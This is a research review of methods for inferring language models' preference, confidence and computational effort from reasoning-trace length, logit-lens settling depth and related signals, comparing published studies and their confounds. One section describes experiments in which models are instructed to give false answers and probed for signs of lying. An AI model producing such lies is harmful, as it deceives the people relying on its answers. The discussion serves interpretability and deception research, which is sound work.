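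McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task. Forming an acronym from the second letter of each word took o1-preview far more tokens than using the first letter, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%). Effort can differ, then, even when the error rate barely does. Ciphers that shift the alphabet by 12 places also took many more tokens than the common 13-place version. But the rarer versions may need more steps, and on three other task types the two versions took almost the same number of tokens.

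Some of the variation in effort clearly comes from the question. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared people and models on content-moderation decisions about pairs of posts. For all six models tested, pairs on which the model used more reasoning tokens also took people longer. A doubling of tokens was associated with human response times that were 6% to 21% longer. A model's preference against an output can't slow people down, so this shared variation must come from the posts themselves.

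Layer depth raises similar problems. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, determiners reach the top rank much earlier than nouns. A word's position in the answer matters as well as its frequency. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in place, as "York" is after "New". Comparing the first token of one answer with the second token of another could therefore produce a difference of several layers that is unrelated to which answer the model prefers.

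The frequency pattern also depends on the lens. With the plain logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, the early predictions are dominated by rare tokens instead of common ones. To check that training had not caused the tuned lens to favour common tokens, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the contribution of the word "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still among the most frequent early predictions, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of training, although the check covered only one word.

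### Measure preference with an immediate answer

To identify the close questions, an analyst needs a measure of preference that doesn't come from the effort under study. One option is to make the model answer at once and read off the probabilities. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with EF-32B, a model trained to forecast news events. After each question they inserted an empty reasoning trace and the marker that opens the final answer, so the model had to answer immediately. They compared ten such answers per question with ten ordinary ones.

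The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions in the main test set, and 64% and 56% in two others. Stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.90. Reasoning mostly strengthened an existing preference, raising the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of the questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model reached the correct answer after reasoning in only 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

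A single pass through the model recovered the distribution of immediate answers, which agreed closely with the distribution from repeated sampling (r = 0.98). Sarfati and colleagues also used the spread of this distribution to decide which questions needed full reasoning, saving 30% to 47% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. For this model, the spread is a useful indicator of how close a question is.

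The analyst should record the probability of each answer option, not just the model's answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 by closing the reasoning trace and generating a single token at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable token. This method shows which option is most probable, but not how much more probable it is than the others.

The model's preference when it answers immediately may also differ from its preference after reasoning, as it did on a third of EF-32B's test questions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Turning reasoning on changed how much extra money it took for the model to choose the later payment, so two payments it valued about equally without reasoning might not have been close with it.

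On tasks that require a search for a solution, the immediate answer may not be valid. When *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) closed the reasoning channel in four models and supplied the beginning of the answer, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. Both changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. In another experiment, the paper cut reasoning traces at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. This method can track how a preference develops, but the later measurements depend on the reasoning already done.

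### Compare attempts at the same question

The next step is to compare attempts at the same question that ended in different answers. As in the adjustment for difficulty, each question gets its own intercept, so close and clear questions are no longer mixed together.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) applies a similar principle to people's response times. It treats a fast response as a sign of a strong preference, but only relative to other responses in the same group, such as those from one annotator, because some people are faster than others. In simulations, it matched a standard method that ignores response times, with only 61% to 83% of the data. A control trained on shuffled times showed that the gain came from the information in the times. An analyst of model effort can use a similar control by repeatedly shuffling the effort measurements among the attempts at each question,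 recomputing the gap in effort between answers, and checking how often a shuffled gap is as large as the real one.

A within-question comparison gives little weight to the questions on which B is most clearly less preferred, because the model seldom chooses B there. In an ordinary regression with equal numbers of attempts per question, a question's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of A answers. That is 0.25 for the close questions in the example and 0.0475 for the clear ones, so the close questions have 84% of the total weight. If the extra effort of 0.5 for B applied only on the clear questions, the regression would estimate it at 0.08. There is also a 36% chance that 20 attempts at a clear question produce no B answers. Reporting the gap separately for each level of preference strength avoids the averaging problem but still requires many attempts.

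The direction of causation is also uncertain. The model may make a mistake early in a trace that both lengthens the trace and leads to an unusual answer, B. The extra length would then precede the choice of B, and producing B would take no extra computation.

Repeated sampling doesn't help with layer depth if the model answers directly with one token. The layers run before the token is randomly drawn, so an attempt that ends in A and one that ends in B have the same hidden states before the draw. Any difference in computation between the two answers must come from the prompt or the earlier text.

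### Match the options on frequency and probability

When the model answers in words, the answer it prefers less is often also the rarer word. The analyst should therefore choose options that are about equally common, counting their occurrences with the model's own tokeniser, as Gupta and colleagues did on English Wikipedia. The options should also have the same number of tokens, because the first token of a long answer appears later than a one-token answer does.

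To match answers on log-probability, the analyst must choose which log-probability to use, because a string has one on its own and another after the question. With only two options, the less-preferred one always has a probability below 0.5 after the question, so matching preferred and less-preferred answers on that probability would leave nothing to compare. The analyst can instead match them on their log-probability after a neutral prompt such as "The answer is". Values of −6.0 and −6.2 would be a close match, but with −6.0 and −9.0, one option would be 20 times as likely as the other before the model saw the question.

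With three or more options, matching outputs on their probability after the question can show whether having a more probable alternative increases computational effort, separately from the effect of the output's own low probability. For example, an output with a probability of 0.4 may be the most probable option, with two alternatives at 0.3 each, or it may be less probable than a single alternative at 0.6. But these cases come from different questions, which may differ in difficulty and in how close the options are.

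Matched words can still differ in other ways, such as their grammatical role or how strongly they are associated with the question. Corpus counts may also be poor estimates of how often a word occurred in the model's training data. Matching also doesn't remove any extra computation needed to turn a chosen answer into the letter that stands for it.

### Permute the answer labels

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to decide on an option and then produce the matching letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that these are separate steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the hidden state, to identify the winning option on school science questions. The probes could identify it in the middle layers directly after the last option, but at the tokens just before the answer they were reliable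 only in the later layers.

Wong and colleagues tested whether the early signal represented the option or its letter by randomly reassigning the letters, keeping the options in order, and applying the same probes without retraining them. At the end of the options, the probes still located the winning option but failed to predict its new letter. Just before the answer, they predicted the letter almost perfectly in the late layers but no longer located the option. The model apparently chooses an option by its content first and attaches the letter later.

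The depth at which a letter settles therefore includes the layers needed to attach it to the chosen option. If a model has trouble producing "D", it will seem uncertain about whatever option D contains. A default label has a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues found that on a sentiment task, the leading provisional label in Pythia-6.9B was on average "positive" until the last layer. An answer of "negative" would then tend to settle late even for a plainly hostile review.

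Permuting the labels so that every option appears with every letter spreads these effects evenly, but unusual arrangements may have effects of their own. Reassigning the letters substantially changed how Qwen3-8B represented the options, whereas Llama's representations depended more on the order of the options in the list. Alternatively, an analyst can keep the letters in alphabetical order and rotate the options among them. With four options, four rotations pair each option with every letter once, but they also move it to every position in the list, so the effects of letter and position remain mixed.

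Averaging over the arrangements can also hide the fact that a model is ignoring the content. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines position lock, in which a model's choice depends on where an option appears. Suppose a model always picks the first of two options. If the order is reversed on half the trials, it chooses A and B equally often and seems to find the choice close, even though it may have answered with little effort and a strong preference for the first position. Analysts should therefore report the choices for each arrangement as well as the average.

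More reasoning may not remove the problem. In a test of Claude Opus 5 with 40 trials per item, the researchers varied the reasoning-effort setting over its full range. Higher settings made the model reason more often but had no detectable effect on the pattern of choices. The test covered only one model and one wording.

### Prefill each option in turn

The previous controls all let the model choose its answer. With prefilling, the analyst chooses instead, by writing the beginning of the model's reply. The model continues once from A and once from B on every question, so B no longer comes mainly from close questions. In the example where B really does require extra computation, A would average 1.5 and B 2.0, assuming B still requires it when the analyst supplies the answer. The gap would be 0.5 whatever the mix of close and clear questions.

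That assumption is doubtful because prefilling B removes the step under study, which is producing B. The analyst can only measure what happens afterwards, such as how many tokens the model writes or how late its next predictions settle. If B conflicts with the answer the model would have given, the model may write a long correction. This would raise the measured effort for B, even though the extra tokens come from correcting B rather than producing it.

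Beginning a reply with an improbable answer also changes the context. The reply may be unlike anything the model would have written, and its later behaviour may be unusual for that reason alone. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler tokens can improve a model's answers even though they are the same for every question and carry no information about it. The paper does not attribute the improvement to extra computation alone, because inserted tokens also change the positions of other tokens and the pattern of attention between them. Using options of equal length reduces this problem, and a filler of the same length provides a baseline for the effect of inserting any text.

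### Forcing a second choice

The most direct test would be to make a model give its second choice and measure the added computation. A search found no published experiment that does this. The closest studies instruct models to answer falsely, and their results conflict.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. When the model was told to lie, possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared at these tokens in the middle and late layers. The researchers suggest that the model may do significant computation there to prepare the lie. However, the lens shows which words the hidden state favours; it doesn't measure how much processing a lie takes compared with a true answer.

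Another study, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), found no sign of a delay. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" under three kinds of instruction, including one to deceive. Under all three, the probes' accuracy peaked at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. But a probe can detect information before the model uses it, and the researchers suspect that the model switches to the false answer in later layers.

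Once the instruction is in the prompt, the false answer is usually the most probable one, so neither experiment strictly forces the model to produce an output it prefers less. Any extra computation could come from following the instruction rather than from overriding a preference.

A better experiment would first measure preference strength for each question without such an instruction. Separate runs would then assign the model its first or second choice with otherwise identical instructions, rotating the labels and matching the options as above. This follows the advice in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) to vary time pressure and difficulty independently. If effort depends only on how close the options are in preference, it should fall as the preference gets stronger, by the same amount for both assigned answers. If overriding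 a preference takes effort of its own, the second choice should take more effort than the first on the same question, probably with a larger difference where the preference is stronger. The experiment should also include questions on which the second choice is correct, because if effort follows preference, the right answer to those questions would look like the doubtful one.

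## Does a longer reasoning trace show low confidence?

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces when their answers are wrong. If this happens because a model keeps working while it is unsure, counting tokens measures confidence without extra computation. But the same pattern would appear if length reflected only the difficulty of the question.

### Length before and after reasoning training

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning training makes trace length a useful confidence score. The researchers tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all descended from Qwen2.5, so they could compare them with the ordinary models they were built on. The ten datasets covered general knowledge, medicine and science, and included multiple-choice and free-response questions. For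 comparison, the researchers also asked the models to state their confidence, using three prompts.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which disputes part of this argument, reports an AUROC for length of 0.56 to 0.60 in the ordinary models and 0.62 to 0.79 in the reasoning models. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger reasoning models, it averaged 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions to 0.810 on TriviaQA. Length did about as well as stated confidence, and it worked even when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

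The two scores were only loosely correlated, so combining them helped. When Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them, the sum beat each score alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt among the larger models. Counting tokens can therefore help a user decide which answers to check, whether or not the count measures confidence.

To test whether length was only a proxy for difficulty, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into difficulty levels. Correct traces got longer as the level rose, but length still had an AUROC above 0.5 within each level. The researchers conclude that length captures something besides difficulty.

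The levels are too coarse to support that conclusion. They are GPT-4o's ratings, not OpenThinker2's error rates, and problems within a level can differ a good deal. If a level contained equal numbers of problems that OpenThinker2 gets right 95% and 65% of the time, and it always wrote more on the second kind, length would have an AUROC of 0.73 within that level. But length would not help distinguish a correct attempt at a problem from an incorrect one. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of difficulty might be more closely related to length.

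### Did the training algorithm create the pattern?

Reasoning training could also link length to error directly. In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, a model writes several answers to a problem, and each gets an advantage A, which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. GRPO then divides the advantage by the answer's length L, so each token gets a credit of

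A / L

A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only 0.0002 if it has 5,000. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty on wrong answers by making them longer. For right answers, training favors shorter ones.

Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by length. Across the ten datasets, the average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. Since it also rose with Dr. GRPO, the division by length can't be the whole explanation for the increase.

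The increase is small, though, and TriviaQA accounts for nearly half of it. Without TriviaQA, the average rises only from 0.560 to 0.581 with Dr. GRPO. Stated confidence got worse, falling from 0.618 to 0.569. The experiment gives little information about the larger effect in the 32-billion-parameter models. One of them, Skywork-OR1, was also trained without the division by length and showed a clear gap between right and wrong traces, but its developers started from a model that had already learned to reason.

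The TriviaQA results also show why average trace lengths are a poor guide. After GRPO, traces averaged 2,846 characters for wrong answers and 795 for right ones. The medians were only 836 and 631, so a few very long traces produced most of the gap between the averages. After Dr. GRPO, the averages were much closer, at 1,314 and 1,003, yet the AUROC was slightly higher (0.683 against 0.643).

### Reasoning on and off in the same weights

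*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested whether length is informative only in models trained to reason. Its main comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights. It also tested two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models, which it describes as having no reasoning training. Every model answered each of 1,171 problems eight times.

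On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the AUROC of length was high in all eight cases:

| Model | Reasoning trace | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.838 |

The mean was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The study reports that its original prediction, that length would be more informative with reasoning, failed.

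The equal means come from two different comparisons. With the same weights, length did slightly better with reasoning on, by 0.030 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.011 for the larger one. This doesn't test the effect of reasoning training, because the Qwen3 weights have had that training even when the trace is switched off. The two Gemma models, which haven't had it, are enough to show that length can work without reasoning training on these problems, but not to estimate how much difference the training makes.

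Length was less reliable on the other four benchmarks combined. In six of the eight cases, its AUROC fell more than that of any other signal the study compared. But the probability of the answer tokens became a better predictor in six cases.

The token limit may also have inflated some of the results. The study graded answers by exact match, which prevents the grader from favouring short answers, but an attempt that ran out of tokens before answering still counted as wrong. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave no usable answer in 7.8% of its attempts at AIME, a set of harder competition problems. These made up 28% of its wrong attempts on AIME, compared with about a tenth on MATH-500.

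### Can answer format explain the disagreement?

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* attributes the disagreement with Devic and colleagues to the format of the questions. The AUROC of trace length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The paper argues that trace lengths vary little on the kind of questions Devic and colleagues used, but vary widely and track difficulty on competition mathematics.

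Multiple choice also limits what any confidence score can achieve, because a model can guess correctly. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance c of guessing right,

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

No score based on the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a

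Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions right, after the study excluded replies that matched no option. By this formula, it got only 18% of the questions right without guessing, and even a perfect confidence score would have an AUROC of about 0.735. But the maximum AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, so guessing explains little of the weakness there.

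Format is probably not the whole explanation either. All the open-ended problems were mathematics, while the multiple-choice questions also covered other subjects, so the comparison can't separate format from subject. Multiple-choice traces could also be long, with Qwen3-8B averaging 9,458 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 5,251 on the open-ended MATH-500. OpenThinker2's AUROC for length was similar on TriviaQA (0.810), which has no answer options, and on two multiple-choice datasets, MedQA (0.795) and MMLU (0.787).

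A more specific explanation is that length is a good signal of confidence when questions need very different amounts of writing. On mathematics problems, even a model without reasoning training writes out its steps, and harder problems need more of them. On factual questions, a model without this training may answer in a sentence whether or not it knows the answer, and start to write more on hard questions only after the training. This explanation would fit both studies, and an analyst could test it by giving models the same problems with and without answer options, before and after reasoning training.

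If this explanation is right, length does best on MATH-500 largely because it increases with problem difficulty. A high AUROC there would then be weak evidence that length measures confidence.

### Between questions and within one

Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty, and people are a useful contrast to models. Wang used data from visual puzzles (H-ARC), short questions about physical and social situations (INTUIT), and problems about relations between items (Cortes). On the visual puzzles, the models tended to write more on problems that took people longer, but the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

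Wang then compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The table gives the difference in length or time, converted from Wang's log-scale estimates.

| Task | People: right attempts compared with wrong ones | Models: right attempts compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| INTUIT | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer |

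People who spent longer on a visual puzzle were more likely to solve it. The difference roughly halved once Wang accounted for the number of changes they made to the answer grid, so part of the reason is that they did more work. Some failures were quick attempts with few changes, which suggests that people sometimes gave up. A long attempt can therefore be a sign of persistence that leads to a solution.

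Cortes shows why the within-question comparison matters for models too. Across all problems, each of the six reasoning models wrote longer traces when it was wrong, but on the same problem, correct attempts were longer. The pooled pattern came from harder problems, so an analyst who looked only at the pooled data would have wrongly concluded that length signals error.

The Cortes result is fragile. Each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction reversed when Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, with the models' right attempts about 39% shorter than their wrong ones. Because there were far more human attempts, the adjustment for each problem mostly reflected how long people took. If trace length increases more steeply with difficulty than human response time does, this adjustment doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty from the models'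 results. Analysing the models separately avoids that problem but relies on very few errors.

Even the separate analyses compare attempts by different models. *Don't Overthink It* (Hassid et al., 2025) made a more direct comparison by sampling several reasoning chains from one model for the same question, and found that the shorter chains were more often correct. Question difficulty can't explain this result, so length does contain some information about the individual attempt.

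That information need not reflect confidence. A model that makes an early mistake may write thousands of tokens revising its equations to make them agree, then give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. It may also get stuck repeating itself. In Wang's data, wrong Cortes traces contained 7.4 percentage points more repeated phrases than right ones of similar length. Length would identify these failures even if confidence had no effect on how much the model wrote.

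### Does length help to choose between attempts?

In majority voting, a model answers the same problem several times and returns the most common answer. A confidence-weighted vote uses a score to give more weight to attempts that appear more reliable. The score is useful here only if it differs between attempts at the same problem. If it varies only from problem to problem, all attempts at a problem get the same weight, and the result is the same as in an ordinary vote.

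*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven ways of weighting votes across eight attempts per problem. Six used a single signal each, including one that used length, and the seventh used a learned combination of signals. Across eight models and five datasets, none of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over plain majority voting after correction for multiple tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

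This would be expected if the signals mostly measured difficulty, but it doesn't rule out that they contain other information. If six of eight attempts agree, the other two need more than three times the average weight of the six to change the outcome, even if they agree with each other. Reasoning can make such a change even harder because wrong answers agree more often. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, with a median increase of 13 percentage points. The signals could therefore carry moderately useful information about individual attempts and still change the outcome of few votes.

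The study also didn't test methods that discard some attempts before voting. Keeping only the shortest chains relies more heavily on length than a weighted vote does, so Hassid and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the voting results.

In the same study, length added little to a prediction that already used agreement among the eight answers. When the two were fitted together, length had a standardised weight between −0.02 and 0.54, and agreement had one between 0.83 and 1.97. Agreement partly reflects difficulty, since a model usually gives more varied answers to questions it often gets wrong. A user who can sample eight answers may therefore gain little from also counting tokens.

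### Hedging and forking tokens

Devic and colleagues propose that trace length works as a measure of uncertainty because longer traces contain more forking tokens, words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to occur where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread and the text could easily have continued differently. For each dataset, they identified the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted how often these appeared in each trace. In the two reasoning models they examined, the median correlation between this count and trace length was well above 0.8.

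For OpenThinker2, the count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best token for each dataset, which was "maybe" in seven of the ten, gave nearly as high an average, 0.724. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best token after seeing which answers were correct.

A longer trace contains more of almost every word, so a count of hedging expressions could just be measuring length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* makes this argument. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the study removed the part of the count that length could predict.

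That adjustment can't show which explanation is right, because it also removes the effect of any doubt that makes a model both hedge and write more. Other evidence suggests that hedging carries some information beyond length. The number of hedges divided by length still had an AUROC of 0.611, and on H-ARC, Wang found 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong traces than in right ones, after controlling for length, problem and model. On Cortes, however, the main difference was repetition.

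High entropy at a forking token can also occur without uncertainty about the answer. A model may split its probability between starting a sentence with "Alternatively" and "Another" while giving nearly all of it to one answer. To test whether the two kinds of uncertainty are linked, an analyst could stop the trace at each forking token, force an answer, and check whether the probabilities of the possible answers are more evenly spread there than at other tokens.

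### Lengthening a trace without adding information

If trace length measured confidence, making a trace longer should go with lower confidence. *U-Space* tested this on Gemma 4 with 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is. The researchers first got an answer with an empty reasoning trace. They then filled the trace with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on), up to 20,000, followed by the same answer. At every length, they checked that the model would still choose that answer.

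A score that treated shorter traces as more confident would move the same correct answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom as the counting in its trace got longer. Scores that add up uncertainty over the tokens rose, while scores that average it fell towards the low uncertainty of the counting. A score based on the model's internal state at the end of the trace changed modestly and then levelled off.

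The experiment shows that a reasoning trace can get longer without the answer changing. It doesn't show that confidence stayed the same, because an answer can remain the most probable one while its probability falls. Counting is also very different from the text a model writes when it works on a problem, so the length of that text could still be informative about confidence.

*U-Space* therefore also examined natural traces from three reasoning models on four benchmarks. Length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.686. Among traces of similar length, this necessarily fell, to 0.524. But the AUROC for average token entropy fell only 1.5 percentage points, from 0.673, and the AUROC for the study's own score, which combines entropy with the internal reading, fell 1.8 points, from 0.711. Both scores capture differences between right and wrong answers that length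 can't, although most of the comparisons are still between different questions.

### Giving the model a larger reasoning budget

Extra reasoning may change a model's confidence when the model can use the extra tokens. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the reasoning budget of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. If the model tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the model had to answer and state its confidence. Every question got the same budget, so the length of the reasoning could not indicate which questions were hard.

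Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised it to about 0.80, and the longest budgets raised it to 0.88. With more reasoning, average confidence stayed at around 95% for correct answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

On mathematics problems, accuracy also rose, so better answers may explain part of the improvement. Factual questions provide a cleaner test because accuracy barely changed, from 51% without reasoning to 53% with a budget of 200 tokens. The AUROC of stated confidence still rose from 0.66 to 0.84, so the extra tokens mainly improved the model's reports of how reliable its answers were.

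Podolak and Verma suggest that the model has no stored confidence to report and has to generate alternatives before it can judge its answer. In support, they found that a second model could recover similar confidence scores by reading only the trace. But their comparison method points to a narrower conclusion. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers to each question without reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.88, so the model's output probabilities already contained information about which answers were reliable, even if the model couldn't state it in a single short reply.

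Other work has found that reasoning makes models more overconfident. According to the summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that overconfidence increased with deeper reasoning, and Fu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. When Ghosal and colleagues (2025) forced models to continue past the point where they would normally stop, the models' answers became more varied and less accurate.

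Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Podolak and Verma used AUROC, which ignores calibration, so a larger budget can improve the ranking while leaving the model about 80% confident in wrong answers. But confidence in wrong answers fell in their study, which does conflict with Fu and colleagues' result. The studies differ in both their questions and their methods, and no experiment has yet varied the two separately.

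None of these findings supports a simple rule that more tokens mean less confidence. Reasoning can reveal doubt, resolve it, or make a model more confident in a wrong answer. The effect also depends on whether the model continued reasoning on its own or an experimenter forced it to.

### Tokens written after the answer has settled

A model may settle on an answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model, for instance, favoured the same answer with and without reasoning on most questions. *Reasoning Theater* forced answers from partly finished traces and found that the models had often settled on an answer well before the end. The tokens written after that point add computational effort but do not necessarily reflect doubt.

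Suppose two attempts at a problem both settle on the final answer after 400 tokens. One stops at 500, while the other checks its arithmetic, tries a second method and stops at 2,500. The second trace is five times as long, perhaps because the model learned in training to check its work. If the check succeeds, the longer attempt may even deserve more confidence.

The toggle experiment gives a rough idea of how often long traces are unnecessary. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's average token use on MATH-500 from 878 to 4,376 and its accuracy from 86.1% to 95.9%. If each attempt with reasoning off is paired with an attempt at the same problem with reasoning on, both must be right in at least 82% of pairs on average. The model could therefore solve most of these problems with far fewer tokens. This suggests that much of the extra text wasn't needed, though it doesn't show when the model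 settled on an answer within the longer trace.

Early commitment also makes the probability of the final answer hard to interpret. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* summarises results from Bahuguna (2026), who compared attempts that agreed with the majority with those that didn't. The model favoured its final answer just as strongly in the minority attempts, with a median gap of 20.52 on the logarithmic scale, or odds of about 800 million to 1. By the time it gives a final answer, the model is mostly repeating a conclusion it has already reached in the trace.

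Qwen3-8B had a related reversal in the toggle experiment. In the fitted combination of six signals, with the other five held fixed, a higher probability for the answer tokens predicted a correct answer with reasoning off (a weight of +0.129) and a wrong one with reasoning on (−0.176). The negative weight doesn't show that a higher probability, considered alone, predicts a wrong answer. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

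A better test would count the tokens before and after the answer settles separately. The analyst can cut each trace at regular intervals, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of each option. The answer settles at the first cut after which the most probable option no longer changes. If a longer trace reflects low confidence, wrong attempts should settle later than right ones at the same question, and the options should have similar probabilities until then. If wrong attempts settle just as early but continue for longer, their extra length comes from tokens generated after the answer has settled.

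## Does late settling inside the network show low confidence?

A model's prediction can settle within a single pass through the layers, as well as over a reasoning trace. If the provisional answer keeps changing until the late layers when confidence is low, then answers that settle late should be wrong more often. Settling depth would then provide a confidence score without repeated sampling. But settling depth is only an estimate of effort, and it depends on how the analyst reads predictions from the layers.

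### Prediction depth and two later measures

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined prediction depth as the number of layers after which a network's final answer no longer changes. To read a provisional answer from a layer, they compared the image's hidden state there with those of the training images, and took the most common label among the 30 nearest. With ŷ_ℓ for the provisional answer at layer ℓ and ŷ for the network's final answer,

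prediction depth = min { ℓ : ŷ_j = ŷ for every j ≥ ℓ }

For language models, researchers usually take the most probable token under the logit lens or the tuned lens instead.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole distributions rather than top answers. They use the logit lens to get a distribution p_{t,ℓ} for token t at layer ℓ, and measure its distance from the distribution at the last layer, L, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

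D_{t,ℓ} = H((p_{t,L} + p_{t,ℓ}) / 2) − ½ H(p_{t,L}) − ½ H(p_{t,ℓ})

where H is entropy. The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. Their settling depth is

c_t = min { ℓ : min_{j ≤ ℓ} D_{t,j} ≤ g }

with the threshold g set to 0.5. A token that settles in roughly the last 15% of layers counts as a deep-thinking token, and the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response of T tokens:

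DTR = (1/T) × (number of tokens with c_t ≥ ⌈0.85 L⌉)

The refinement area, from Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, adds up the model's remaining doubt at each layer. Their probe runs a hidden state through the model's last m layers before decoding it. C_k^(m) is the combined probability of the K most probable tokens at layer k, averaged over the output, and

Ω = Σ_{k ≥ i₀} (1 − C_k^(m))

where i₀ is the start of the final stretch of layers over which C rises without a break.

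Suppose an eight-layer model has to name the capital of Illinois, and only two answers have any probability. The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from layer 8, in bits.

| Layer | Springfield | Chicago | Distance from final distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
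| 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The prediction depth is 6, because Springfield leads from layer 6 onwards. It also leads at layer 2 but loses the lead at layer 3. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a settling depth of 1, since the distance at layer 1 is already below 0.5. The formula uses the smallest distance so far, so the later swing to Chicago doesn't change the result. If the distance also had to stay below 0.5, the settling depth would be 6. With a threshold of 0.1, both versions give 7, which is late enough to count as deep thinking in an eight-layer model.

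A threshold of 0.5 is harder to meet with a full vocabulary, where early layers often favour unrelated tokens. If the last layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer must give that token a probability of about 0.29 to come within 0.5 bits of the last layer.

With K = 1 and m = 0, i₀ is 6 because the top probability falls from 0.90 at layer 5 to 0.55 at layer 6, then rises to 0.95 at layer 8. The refinement area is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70. This measures preference strength and not correctness, so the 0.90 probability for Chicago at layer 5 would count as little remaining doubt even though Chicago is the wrong answer.

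### Correlations built into the formulas

The refinement area, Ω, is directly linked to the final probability. When m is 0, its last term is 1 minus the top-K probability of the model's actual output. When m is larger, the hidden state from m layers before the end passes through the last m layers as it normally would, so its term is the same. If that layer is in the sum, Ω will tend to be lower when the final probability is higher, whatever happens in the other layers.

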